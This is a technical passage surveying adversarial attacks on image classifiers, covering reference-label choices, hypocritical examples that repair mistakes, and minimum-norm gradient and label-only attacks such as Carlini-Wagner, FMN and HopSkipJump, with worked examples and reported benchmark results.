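Whether an untargeted attack can start on the wrong side depends on the choice of reference label. Suppose the four-class classifier misclassifies an unmodified photograph of a cat, giving it the same logits as version B in the earlier example (2.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog, 2.6 for fox and −1 for car). If the reference label is the true label, cat, U is again 1.0, so the goal is met at the start. If it is the predicted label, dog, U is 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4, so the attacker must still change the image to meet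 the goal.

The starting condition always holds for the predicted label, apart from ties. The predicted class has the highest logit by definition, so no other class can have a positive lead over it.

Some papers use both the predicted label and the true label as the reference label without comment. Cheng and colleagues pose the problem as finding a nearby x whose prediction differs from that of the original input, so the reference label is the original prediction. They then define the distance g with the true label, which can break the algorithm when the classifier is wrong about the original input. Their procedure for updating g starts from the previous distance and, if the classifier doesn't predict the reference label there, reduces the distance by 1% at a time until it does. If the classifier mislabels the original input and every point along the way, this loop, as written, never ends.

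Carlini and Wagner use the true label and accept that an input the classifier already gets wrong needs no change. They point out that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, their best-case attack, which tries every wrong class and keeps the easiest, needs a change of 0 in 20% of cases.

Using the predicted label removes these zeros but changes what the attack measures. For the cat photograph, the attack succeeds when the classifier stops outputting dog. The new output might be fox, which replaces one mistake with another, or cat, which is correct, so in neither case does the attack turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

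Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, separate the two measurements with exact formulas. Let e be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Let A be the share of correctly classified inputs that an attacker can turn into errors within the budget, and S the share of misclassified inputs whose prediction an attacker can change to anything else. Then

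adversarial risk = e + (1 − e) × A

stability risk = (1 − e) × A + e × S

Adversarial risk compares predictions with the true label and counts every input that is misclassified or that an attacker can cause to be misclassified. Stability risk instead uses the classifier's original prediction as the reference, so it counts every input whose prediction an attacker can change. Both include the new errors, (1 − e) × A. Adversarial risk also includes all the original errors, while stability risk includes only those where an attacker can change the prediction. The two risks therefore differ by e × (1 − S), the share of inputs that are misclassified and whose prediction an attacker cannot change.

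In their measurements, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, an image classifier that learned from attacked images, classified 84.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 52.0%. The adversarial risk found by the attack was therefore 48.0%, made up of 15.9 points of original mistakes and 32.1 points of new errors. A separate attack found perturbations that corrected mistakes on 12.8% of all test images. Adding this to the new errors gives a stability risk of at least 44.9%. That is close to the adversarial risk, but more than a quarter of it comes from images that the network originally misclassified and an attacker can correct.

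### The starting condition for targeted attacks

A targeted attack needs T_t to be negative at the start, which means that the classifier does not yet output t. This holds whenever the classifier labels the original input correctly and t is some other class. Correct classification isn't necessary, though, because a misclassified input is also on the correct side of the boundary if the classifier assigns it a class other than t.

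The cat photograph that the classifier labels dog gives an example of each case:

| Goal | Margin at the start | Valid start? | Meaning of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave cat, the true label | 1.0 | No | Already met |
| Leave dog, the predicted label | −0.4 | Yes | The prediction changes, possibly to cat |
| Reach dog | 0.4 | No | Already met |
| Reach fox | −0.4 | Yes | One wrong label replaces another |
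| Reach cat | −1.0 | Yes | The classifier is now right |

Targeting the class the classifier already predicts is also trivial, because the solution is a perturbation of zero. Gambella and colleagues note that this happens, and no misclassification takes place, when the target is the input's label y. That is true if the classifier outputs y for the original input. If it outputs another class, targeting y requires a nonzero perturbation, which corrects the classifier's mistake, as in the last row of the table.

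Choosing a target that differs from the true label does not rule out the trivial case either, because the model already assigns a misclassified input to one of the wrong classes. In Carlini and Wagner's average-case attack, the target is a random class other than the correct one. With ten classes and an accuracy of 80%, about 2.2% of the draws (20% times one in nine) would hit the class that the model already outputs. Their best-case attack reports the distance to the easiest wrong class, which would be zero for all of the misclassified inputs, or 20% of the results. Their worst-case attack reports the distance to the hardest wrong class. With at least three classes, that distance is above zero even for a misclassified input, unless classes tie, because there is at least one wrong class that the model does not already predict.

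To avoid trivial targets, an evaluator has to check that t differs from both the true label and the model's prediction on the original input.

### Perturbations that repair mistakes

Finding the smallest perturbation that moves a misclassified input into its true class is a valid minimum-norm problem. In the linear example, the minimum is 0.8, the distance from (2, 2) to the boundary. Tao and colleagues call the resulting inputs hypocritical examples. They define an adversarial example as a perturbed version of a correctly classified input that the classifier misclassifies, and a hypocritical example as a perturbed version of a misclassified input that the classifier classifies correctly. In both cases, the perturbation must stay within the budget ε.

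Tao and colleagues consider an attacker who tampers with the data used to check a model before release. Small perturbations could hide the model's mistakes during the check, but the mistakes would reappear in use. To construct such perturbations, they ran projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack that moves the input back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it, but they minimised the cross-entropy of the true label instead of maximising it.

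On CIFAR-10, perturbing images toward their correct class within an L∞ budget of 8/255 raised the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-18 from 94.4% to 100%. It raised the accuracy of another ResNet-18, trained on data in which 90% of the labels were noise, from 9.8% to 100%. Even a small, randomly initialized network with no training went from 8.6% to 99.6%, although larger untrained networks reached only 57% and 41%. Small perturbations can therefore move almost every image into the correct region even when the classifier gets most of the original images wrong.

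Adversarial training makes repair harder. The table compares PGD-AT, which trains on attacked images, with TRADES, which adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the model's output. Its last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Data set | Training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after repair | Share of mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 84.1% | 96.9% | 81% |
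| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.1% | 95.2% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 59.2% | 84.9% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.3% | 82.9% | 60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD-AT | 47.2% | 72.0% | 47% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 47.9% | 75.0% | 52% |

Based on the formulas for the two risks, TRADES might do better because it is designed to reduce stability risk, which includes cases where an attacker corrects an original mistake. PGD-AT is designed to reduce adversarial risk, which counts an original mistake in full whether or not an attacker can correct it. The results fit this explanation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on Tiny-ImageNet, where Tao and colleagues blame a penalty weight that was too small for that data set.

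Targeted attacks from the same misclassified images, using each class in turn as the target, succeeded much less often than the repairs, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A likely reason is that the true class is often the runner-up on a misclassified image, so its margin starts close to zero. Some images may already have been classified as the chosen target, which would count as a success without any change. That would raise the targeted attacks' success rate, so it cannot explain why the repairs did better.

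Attack results give only a lower bound on how many mistakes a perturbation can correct. To get an upper bound, Tao and colleagues tested a network architecture that allows proofs about every perturbation within the budget. For nearly half of the network's errors, they proved that no such perturbation could correct the prediction.

Other researchers had noticed the effect earlier. *Self corrective Perturbations for Semantic Segmentation and Classification* (2017) derives perturbations from the network's own prediction and reports that, even when that prediction is wrong, they can lead the network to correct its mistakes. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) proves, for a theoretical model of the data, that hypocritical perturbations in training data can defeat adversarial training, even though it withstands ordinary adversarial perturbations placed there.

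### Papers that make correct classification part of the definition

Many authors exclude the trivial case by assumption. *Incorrect by Construction* (2020) starts with a network that correctly classifies the original input and seeks the smallest perturbation that produces a different, specified label. A solver checks whether any perturbation within a given size produces that label and, if none does, raises the lower bound on the smallest perturbation's size. If the network already gave the original input the specified label, the solver would find a solution at every size, and the lower bound would stay at zero.

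In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the model classifies the original image correctly, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. They say that evaluating an attack "seems meaningless" when the model gets the original image wrong. Their experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images that all four test models classified correctly.

For targeted attacks, assuming that the model classifies the original input correctly is stricter than necessary, since it excludes valid starts such as the cat photograph with fox as the target. The assumption does guarantee that a successful attack creates a new error, so it is the right requirement for counting new errors. An evaluator who only wants to know whether an attacker can steer the model to a chosen class can use any input that the model does not already assign to that class.

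Nie and colleagues propose an attack that reverses the usual goal. The attacker wants the model to keep giving the correct label to an image that has changed so much that people can hardly recognise it. A correctly classified original already gets that label, so zero perturbation would be a trivial solution here too. Nie and colleagues rule it out by also reversing the distance constraint, so that the perturbation must be at least a certain size. Whether a starting point is trivial therefore depends on both the goal and the distance constraint. With perturbations below 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, nearly all their attacks on the model they had access to succeeded. At 80, success ranged from about 65% to 91% depending on the method.

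### When one budget covers a data set that already contains errors

In all of these problems, each input has its own distance or budget. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao et al., 2025) instead considers an attacker with a single budget for a whole data set. The budget limits how far the attacker can move the data, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. Depending on a parameter p, the limit applies to the average distance (p = 1), the root-mean-square distance (p = 2) or the distance of each input separately (p = ∞). The case p = ∞ is the usual fixed-budget problem. When p is 1 or 2, the attacker can move some inputs farther by moving others less.

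An attacker who wants as many errors as possible should not alter inputs that the model already misclassifies, because they count as errors without any change. Le and colleagues' search algorithm therefore accepts only correctly classified inputs and treats ties as errors.

An attacker who maximises a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that stands in for the number of errors, may use the budget very differently. In the linear example, suppose the attacker can move (0, 0) and (2, 2) by a total distance of 2. With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^U). Moving (0, 0) by 2 brings it to the boundary, which counts as a new error, and raises its cross-entropy from almost 0 to 0.69. Moving (2, 2) by 2 creates no new error but raises its cross-entropy from 4.02 to 14.00. An attacker who maximises total cross-entropy therefore uses the whole budget on (2, 2), which was misclassified from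 the start. Maximising the total margin does not favour (0, 0) either, because each move raises it by 10.

Le and colleagues prove two general results about such losses. The first concerns which losses always rank classifiers in the same order as their error rates do. The only ones that qualify have the form

loss = b_y + a × (1 for an error, 0 otherwise)

where a is positive and b_y may depend on the label but not on the classifier. Cross-entropy, the margin and DLR all fail, because they vary among correct outputs.

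The result holds for attacked data at any positive budget and for unmodified data, where every error is a starting error. Suppose that, before any attack, one classifier is right on nine inputs out of ten, with U = −5 on each, and wrong on the tenth, with U = 1. Its mean margin is −4.4. A second classifier is right on all ten, with U = −1 on each, so its mean margin is −1. A lower mean margin is better for the classifier, so the first looks safer by this measure even though it is the only one that makes a mistake.

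In their second result, Le and colleagues construct a data set and two classifiers for any positive attack budget. The first classifier has a worst-case error rate as close to 100% as desired, and the second has a rate of zero, yet the first has the lower worst-case surrogate loss. This holds for cross-entropy, the margin and DLR. Both classifiers are right about every original input, so errors made before the attack do not explain the mismatch between loss and error rate. Removing misclassified inputs from a data set therefore does not make a surrogate loss reliable for ranking classifiers.

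Le and colleagues also looked for reversals in trained networks, comparing one CIFAR-10 model with eight others. For each pair, they picked an unmodified image that one model misclassified, while the other model classified both the image and all the perturbed versions collected for it correctly. The model that misclassified the image still had the lower cross-entropy. They selected these images to display the reversal, so the examples show that it happens in trained networks but not how often. On the full test set, one of the eight models had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the model it was compared with, for all three values of p.

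## Gradient attacks built on the margin constraint

A white-box attacker who follows the gradient of the margin tries to make the margin positive while keeping the perturbation small. To do both, most minimum-norm attacks add a penalty while the margin is not positive, step to the point where a linear approximation of the margin reaches zero, raise and lower a limit on the perturbation's size, or adjust the weight of the constraint as the attack runs.

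### A penalty for missing the goal

Carlini and Wagner add the unmet goal to the quantity they minimise:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c × max(−T_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the second term measures how far the target's margin falls short of zero, and the constant c sets the price of that shortfall. The linear example from the previous section, U = 3a + 4b − 10, shows what c does when the input starts on the correct side. Moving from (0, 0) a distance s along (3, 4) leaves a shortfall of 10 − 5s, so until the input reaches the boundary at s = 2 the attacker is minimising

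s² + c × (10 − 5s)

This is lowest at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.4, the best perturbation has length 1, halfway to the boundary, so the attack fails. When c is at least 0.8, the minimum is on the boundary, which counts as success under Carlini and Wagner's definition.

Every c above 0.8 gives the same exact minimum, so the reason to prefer the smallest one comes from gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner explain that a large c often makes the first steps greedy, meaning that they follow whichever direction lowers the loss fastest and ignore the distance term. Suppose the attacker in the example uses plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. The first step has length 0.04 when c = 0.8 and length 5 when c = 100, which is far past the boundary at 2. Beyond the boundary the clipped loss is flat, and the distance term shortens the perturbation by only 2% per step. After 46 such steps the input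 crosses back over the boundary, and the next step pushes it far out again. Because the boundary in this example is straight, overshooting only wastes time. Near a curved boundary, a long first step can also leave the search close to a distant part of the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner tested values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, though with larger perturbations. The smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. Choosing the smallest workable c therefore usually does well, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

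The attacker doesn't know the best weight c in advance, so they search for it, raising c after a failed run and lowering it after a successful one. To compare objective functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this binary search, each with 10,000 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to recent gradients. This took 200,000 iterations for one image and one target, although Adam usually came close to its final result within the first 1,000 iterations of a round. The search must be repeated for each image. Rony and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between inputs and between models.

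The pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, where a pixel that has gone too far no longer affects the result and so never comes back. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by optimising a new variable w, with

x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so w can take any value. To reduce the risk of a poor local minimum, they also start from several random points near the original image. They draw these points from a region whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

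The penalty method suits L2 best. The gradient of the L∞ norm depends only on the pixel that has changed most. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, a step that shrinks the first can let the second grow past it, and Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent oscillated between such solutions. The L0 norm has no useful gradient, so for L0 they run the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel whose change contributes least to the goal, until the attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. In that version, c starts very low and doubles after each failure.

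Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks. The untargeted version replaces T_t with U and leaves the search over c unchanged. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) tested the penalty attack with both goals, but it prints the clip as a minimum where the original has a maximum. With κ = 0, an implementation that used the minimum would have a flat loss until the attack succeeded, and so no gradient to follow.

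### Stepping to the zero of a linear margin

If the margin were linear, a formula would give the nearest boundary point, and no search over c would be necessary. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, uses a linear margin as an approximation. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the attack treats the network as if flat boundaries separated its classes, computes the best perturbation for that simplified network and takes a step towards it. It repeats this until the real network misclassifies the input. DeepFool is untargeted and designed for L2.

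MarginAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a similar step. In the notation used here, its L2 version is

new x = x + α × (e − U(x)) / ‖∇U(x)‖² × ∇U(x)

where ∇U is the gradient of the margin, α is the share of the gap to close in one step, and e is the small positive margin at which the attack aims. In the linear example, with α = 1 and e = 0, this is the projection from the previous section, which leads from (0, 0) to (1.2, 1.6). With e = 0.1 it goes slightly farther, to a distance of 2.02, where the margin is 0.1 and the classifier is wrong. For L∞, every coordinate moves by the same amount in the direction that raises U. In the example that amount is 10/(3 + 4), or about 1.43.

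When the boundary is curved, the linear step can move the input farther than necessary. Let U = a² + b − 3 and start from (1, 0), where the margin is −2 and its gradient is (2, 1). One full step with e = 0 leads to (1.8, 0.4), where U is 0.64 and the input is misclassified. An attack that stops at the first success ends here, at a distance of 0.894 from the start, although the nearest boundary point is 0.702 from the start.

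MarginAttack then alternates between two moves, restoration and projection. Restoration is the step above, which can also go backwards when the margin is higher than it needs to be. Projection brings the input closer to the original in a way meant to keep the margin roughly constant. For L2, it slides the input along the surface on which the linearised margin doesn't change. With full-length moves in the example, projection reduces the distance from 0.894 to 0.878, the next restoration reduces it to 0.710, and one more round of both reduces it to 0.702. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the last 20 moves were all restorations, to make sure the attack ended on the wrong side of the boundary.

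Untargeted linearisation is also difficult because the wrong class with the highest logit may not be the closest one. In the original cat photograph, dog trails cat by 1.5 and fox trails by 3. If the gradient of the logit difference has length 1 for dog and 4 for fox, the linear estimates of their distances are 1.5 and 0.75. A step based on U would move toward dog, even though fox is closer by this estimate. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute a separate step for each wrong class during the first few moves and keep the one that ends closest to the original, an approach they adapted from DeepFool. They found this necessary only early in a run.

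Each step in this scan searches for a point where z_k − z_y is zero, which is enough to leave class y. A targeted attack has to use T_t instead, because a third class may score higher than the target. Zhang and colleagues give the targeted constraint, T_t ≥ e, but tested only untargeted attacks. The next table shows the share of MNIST images that each attack misclassified within each of four L2 distances in their tests.

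| Attack | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 17.4% | 44.9% | 69.9% | 84.7% | 1.14 |
| Penalty, 10 rounds of search | 24.9% | 63.2% | 86.0% | 95.4% | 16.02 |
| MarginAttack | 25.7% | 66.3% | 88.4% | 97.1% | 3.01 |

The times come from shorter runs than the success rates. Each attack ran for 200 iterations per run in the timing test, but the penalty attack's success rates come from 2,000 iterations per round. MarginAttack's success rates on MNIST come from 10 random starts with 200 moves each, so the restarts could explain part of its small lead over the penalty attack. On ImageNet, MarginAttack had only one start and the penalty attack had five rounds of search, yet MarginAttack's success rate was still higher at the largest distance tested, at 89.4% compared with 85.6%.

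### Moving the size limit in and out

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, solves a series of fixed-budget problems in which the budget ε changes after every step. If the current input is adversarial, a smaller budget may be enough. If it isn't, the budget may be too small. The rule for the next ε has three cases:

- While the attack has not yet succeeded, ε becomes the current size of the perturbation plus |U| / ‖∇U‖, the linear estimate of the remaining distance.
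- If it has succeeded before but the current input fails, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.
- If the current input succeeds, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far if that is lower.

After each update of ε, the attack takes a step that raises the margin, projects the perturbation back to size ε if it exceeds ε, and clips the pixels to their range. The gradient norm in the first case is the L2 norm for L2 attacks and the sum of absolute values for L∞ attacks. Both γ and the gradient step size shrink over the run, which dampens the oscillation around the boundary.

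In the curved example, the first estimate is 2/√5, or 0.894, and a sufficiently long gradient step takes the input to (1.8, 0.4). With γ at 5%, one of the two starting values that Pintor and colleagues tried, the budget then falls to 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69. Nothing within 0.69 of the original is misclassified, so the attack fails there and the budget rises again to about 0.73. As γ shrinks, the budget oscillates more narrowly and approaches 0.702. The attacker needs neither a penalty constant nor a separate run for each budget.

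For a targeted attack, Pintor and colleagues replace the true label with the target and reverse the sign of the loss. Their loss is the logit of the given label minus the highest other logit, which equals −U for the true label and T_t for the target. The printed algorithm multiplies only the gradient by −1 to lower this loss in untargeted attacks, or by +1 to raise it in targeted ones. The sign of the success test has to change too, as it does in the paper's definition of the targeted loss. Otherwise the algorithm would treat a negative T_t as success, accept the original input at the first step, set the budget to zero and return the image unchanged.

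Pintor and colleagues compared attacks on 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using seven models and about 1,000 queries per run. They tuned each attack's settings for each image, and also tested one common setting for all images. With per-image tuning, the untargeted L2 attack on an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks reached a median perturbation of 1.23, compared with 4.22 for the penalty attack. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of training, the medians were much closer, at 0.61 and 0.67.

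The small query budget put the penalty attack at a disadvantage because it had to divide its iterations among the rounds of its search over c. On that MNIST network, it needed 799 queries to come within 10% of its final median, while FMN needed 94. The penalty attack may therefore still have been improving when the comparison ended.

In the same experiment, FMN's median L2 perturbation was 1.3 to 2 times as large for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones across the seven models.

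### Updating the weight during the attack

Rony and colleagues return to the idea of weighting the constraint, but adjust the weight at every step instead of fixing it for a whole run. They minimise the distance plus a penalty function that depends on the constraint's value h and two parameters, μ and ρ. For an untargeted attack h is DLR⁺, and for a targeted attack it is tDLR⁺, the two modified ratios whose negative values mean success. The slope of the penalty function at the current h becomes the new weight μ:

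if h ≥ 0: new μ = μ + 2μρh + ρ²h²/2

if h < 0: new μ = μ / (1 − ρh)²

The weight therefore rises while the attack is failing, falls once it succeeds and stays the same on the boundary. The parameter ρ controls how strongly μ responds.

The four-class example shows how the weight depends on the attacker's goal. Let μ and ρ both equal 1, the starting values that Rony and colleagues use. For the original cat photograph, h is 0.5 in the untargeted attack, so the rule gives a weight of about 2.1. In version A, where the classifier outputs dog, h is −0.13 and the rule would lower a weight of 1 to about 0.78, shifting emphasis towards a smaller perturbation. If the target is fox, h is 0.55 for the same version A, and the rule would raise the weight to about 2.2.

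In the textbook method, the attacker approximately minimises the objective for the current weight μ before updating μ. Rony and colleagues found this too slow and update both the perturbation and μ at every step. Without averaging, μ jumped to high values, which enlarged the perturbation, so they average each new value of μ with the previous ones. In 1,000-step runs, the running average contributes 90% of μ and the new value from the update rule contributes 10%. On one MNIST digit, averaging reduced the final L2 perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

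If the attack has found no adversarial example after ten more steps and h has not fallen by at least 5% over those steps, ρ increases by a factor of 1.2. The step length stays constant until the first success and then decays to one hundredth of its initial value.

### Comparing the attacks on MNIST

Rony and colleagues compared this attack with the strongest L2 attacks of the time on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They used four networks, one trained normally and three trained to resist attacks. The next table compares their 1,000-step attack with a penalty attack that ran for nine rounds of 1,000 iterations.

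| Network's training | Penalty: success | Penalty: median L2 | Augmented Lagrangian: success | Augmented Lagrangian: median L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.98% | 1.35 | 100% | 1.32 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 99.96% | 2.76 | 100% | 2.59 |
| TRADES, L∞ | 99.99% | 3.32 | 100% | 1.55 |
| CROWN-IBP, L∞ | 2.61% | none | 100% | 1.26 |
| Geometric mean | 40.19% | none | 100% | 1.61 |

The penalty attack succeeded almost always on three of the four networks and almost never on CROWN-IBP, which was trained using computed bounds on how far its outputs can move. Its overall success rate is 40% because the four rates are combined with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, which one very low value pulls down sharply. The ordinary average would be about 76%. The attack has no median on CROWN-IBP because it failed on more than half of the images.

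Rony and colleagues did not test why the penalty attack failed there. Ten times as many iterations per round raised its success rate only from 2.61% to 2.63%. On the TRADES network, the same increase lowered its median perturbation from 3.32 to 2.28, still larger than the augmented Lagrangian attack's 1.55. The failure did not recur on the other data sets. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the penalty attack succeeded every time, and its median perturbation averaged 0.40, against 0.38 for the augmented Lagrangian attack. On three ImageNet networks, it succeeded in 99.83% of cases, and the average medians were 0.57 and 0.35, respectively.

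The newer attack's clearest advantage was that it needed only 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image, compared with more than 8,600 of each for the penalty attack on MNIST. With 100 steps, it still succeeded on 99.72% of MNIST images, but its median rose to 2.38.

### What changes along with the constraint

These results don't establish that updating the weight during a run works better than searching for c between runs, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. The penalty attack uses the plain logit margin and Adam, while Rony and colleagues use DLR⁺, RMSProp with momentum, a first step adapted to each image and a step length that decays only after a success. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

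DDN, an earlier L2 attack by some of the same researchers, is another reason for caution. It raises and lowers a limit on perturbation size and uses cross-entropy, with neither a margin loss nor an augmented Lagrangian. With 1,000 steps it reached the same mean median on MNIST, 1.61, and a success rate of 99.83%. Comparing DDN with FMN doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either. Pintor and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the logit margin, but they also stopped rescaling every perturbation to the full budget, estimated the first budget from the gradient, let γ decay and added the option of starting from an adversarial input.

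Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) separated these choices in *HO-FMN*. In their version of FMN, the budget still grows or shrinks depending on whether the input is misclassified, but the gradient can come from cross-entropy, the logit margin or DLR. The user also chooses among three optimisers and, for plain gradient descent, two rules for the step length, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination and model, an automatic search tries 32 settings and keeps the one with the smallest median perturbation. The first eight settings are spread across the possible range, and the search picks the rest using a statistical model fitted to the results so far. Tuning one combination took about four and a half minutes on their hardware, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run of the attack.

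Mura and colleagues studied untargeted L∞ attacks on 12 robust networks, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. DLR was the most successful loss overall. Gradient descent with DLR and a smoothly decreasing step size ranked among the three best combinations for every CIFAR-10 network and came first for six of the nine. The researchers suggest that DLR makes tuning easier because its gradient depends less on the scale of a network's logits.

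The differences within a network could be tiny, though. On one CIFAR-10 network, gradient descent with the same step-length rule gave a median of 0.051720 with the logit margin and 0.051725 with DLR. Both were slightly worse than Adam with DLR, at 0.051502. The two gradient descent results don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the search also chose different initial step lengths and momentum for them.

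### Targeted runs in an untargeted search

An evaluator who wants the smallest perturbation for each image can use several attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build ensembles from a large pool of minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation that any member finds for each image. The goal is untargeted, so any misclassification counts. Some runs may still aim at a chosen class, but only to guide the search.

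An attack can take its gradient from one margin and use the other to determine success. For example, if version B of the cat photograph came from a run aimed at fox, the targeted attack failed because T_fox is −0.4, but the untargeted search succeeded because U is 1.0, and it can record the distance. Discarding this result would overstate the network's robustness, while counting it as a targeted success would inflate the targeted success rate.

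Running the whole pool takes too many queries for routine use, so Scionis and colleagues decide in advance how many each attack receives. Starting from an empty ensemble, they repeatedly consider adding an attack or giving an existing member more queries. They score each change by how much closer it brings the ensemble, per extra query, to the "attack frontier", the curve given by the best result in the full pool for every image. In their experiments, some members received only 100 to 200 of the maximum 1,000 queries, because further optimisation rarely found a smaller perturbation.

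They tested the ensembles on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences that they had not used to choose the members, and compared the results with those of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks. For L2, the ensemble with 4,000 queries came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries at its standard budget. For L1, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the count rose from 8 of 13 with 4,000 queries to all 13 with 12,000. For L∞, it reached 10. The frontier is only the best result from the pool of attacks, so every attack in the pool may have missed a closer adversarial example.

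## Attacks that see only the predicted label

A label-only attacker sees only the sign of the margin with each query, so it cannot follow the margin's gradient. The sign changes at the decision boundary, which is enough for the attacker to find small perturbations.

HopSkipJump, the label-only attack by Chen and colleagues, defines success by the margins U and T_t, with probabilities in place of logits. The reference label y is the model's prediction for the original input. The attacker sees only an indicator φ, which is +1 if the returned label meets the goal and −1 otherwise. The untargeted and targeted versions of the algorithm differ only in the goal and the input where the search begins.

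### Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary

Every query close to the original input returns −1, so the attacker can't tell from small changes which direction is better. HopSkipJump therefore starts from a second input that already meets the goal and moves it towards the original. The original has a negative margin and the second input has a positive one, so any path between them crosses the boundary.

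For an untargeted attack, the initial input can be anything the model assigns to a class other than y. Chen and colleagues blend the original image with random noise and increase the share of noise until the label changes. Noise is unlikely to produce one chosen class among many, so for a targeted attack they start from a test image of the target class. (One sentence in their description of the algorithm swaps the two methods, but the experimental section has them the right way round.)

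The model itself must assign the initial image to the target class. A photograph of a fox that the model labels dog cannot start an attack targeting fox. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement and uses only target-class images that the model classifies correctly.

### Bisecting towards the original

Take the linear margin 3a + 4b − 10 again, with the original at (0, 0) and the initial adversarial input at (3, 4), where the margin is 15. The attacker queries the midpoint of the segment between them. The midpoint replaces the adversarial end if it meets the goal, and the original end otherwise. The attacker sees only the last column of this table.

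| Query | Point | Margin | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | +1 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | −3.75 | −1 |
| 3 | (1.125, 1.5) | −0.625 | −1 |
| 4 | (1.3125, 1.75) | 0.9375 | +1 |
| 5 | (1.21875, 1.625) | 0.15625 | +1 |

Both ends converge to (1.2, 1.6), at distance 2 from the original. HopSkipJump returns the adversarial end, which lies slightly beyond the boundary, so the result meets the goal.

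Each query halves the interval, so the search needs few queries even for large images. For L2, Chen and colleagues stop when the interval is shorter than d^(−3/2) times the original segment, where d is the number of input values. That takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels. The L∞ version clips every pixel's change to a bound and bisects on that bound instead of along the straight segment.

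The paper's projection formula uses α as the weight of the original input, but its bisection procedure works only if α is the weight of the adversarial input, so anyone implementing the method from the paper should check which meaning applies.

### Finding the boundary's direction from random probes

Bisection finds the nearest boundary point in this example only because (3, 4) happens to lie in the best direction. Starting from an adversarial input at (4, 0), bisection would end at (3.33, 0), at distance 3.33. To find a closer point, the attacker needs the boundary's normal, the direction in which the margin rises fastest.

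HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's normal by sending probes a short distance from a boundary point in random directions. It multiplies each direction by +1 if the probe succeeds and −1 if it fails, then averages the results. Suppose four probes from (3.33, 0) go right, left, up and down. The right and up probes succeed. The left and down probes fail, so the attacker reverses their directions, which makes them as useful as the successful ones. The average points along (1, 1), about 8 degrees from the true normal, (3, 4).

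The attacker then steps in the estimated direction and bisects back towards the original. In round t, the step length is the current distance from the original divided by √t. If the new point doesn't meet the goal, the attacker halves the step until it does. With exact normals, the distance in the example falls from 3.33 to 2.24, 2.08 and 2.03 over three rounds, approaching the minimum of 2.

Most queries are used for probes. Chen and colleagues use 100 probes in the first round and 100√t in round t, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds on ImageNet.

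Chen and colleagues prove that the average direction of the probes approaches the true normal as the probes get shorter, provided that the margin is smooth and the probes start exactly on the boundary. Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, and if the probes are too short to cross back over it, they all succeed and their signs carry no information. The attack therefore uses a bisection tolerance much finer than the probe length. It also subtracts the average sign from each sign, which reduces the random error when most probes land on one side.

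The convergence proof assumes a two-class classifier and an attacker who knows the gradient. It shows that the search approaches a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property when it lies inside the allowed range, but other boundary points can have it too. The proof also requires step lengths that shrink as t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, but the label-only algorithm uses q = 1/2.

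*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) calls Boundary Attack the first prominent attack of this type. It also starts from an adversarial input. At each step it draws a random change that would bring the input closer to the original, keeps the change if the new input still meets the goal, and discards it otherwise. Chen and colleagues see these discarded changes as one source of Boundary Attack's inefficiency, whereas HopSkipJump also uses the signs of failed probes.

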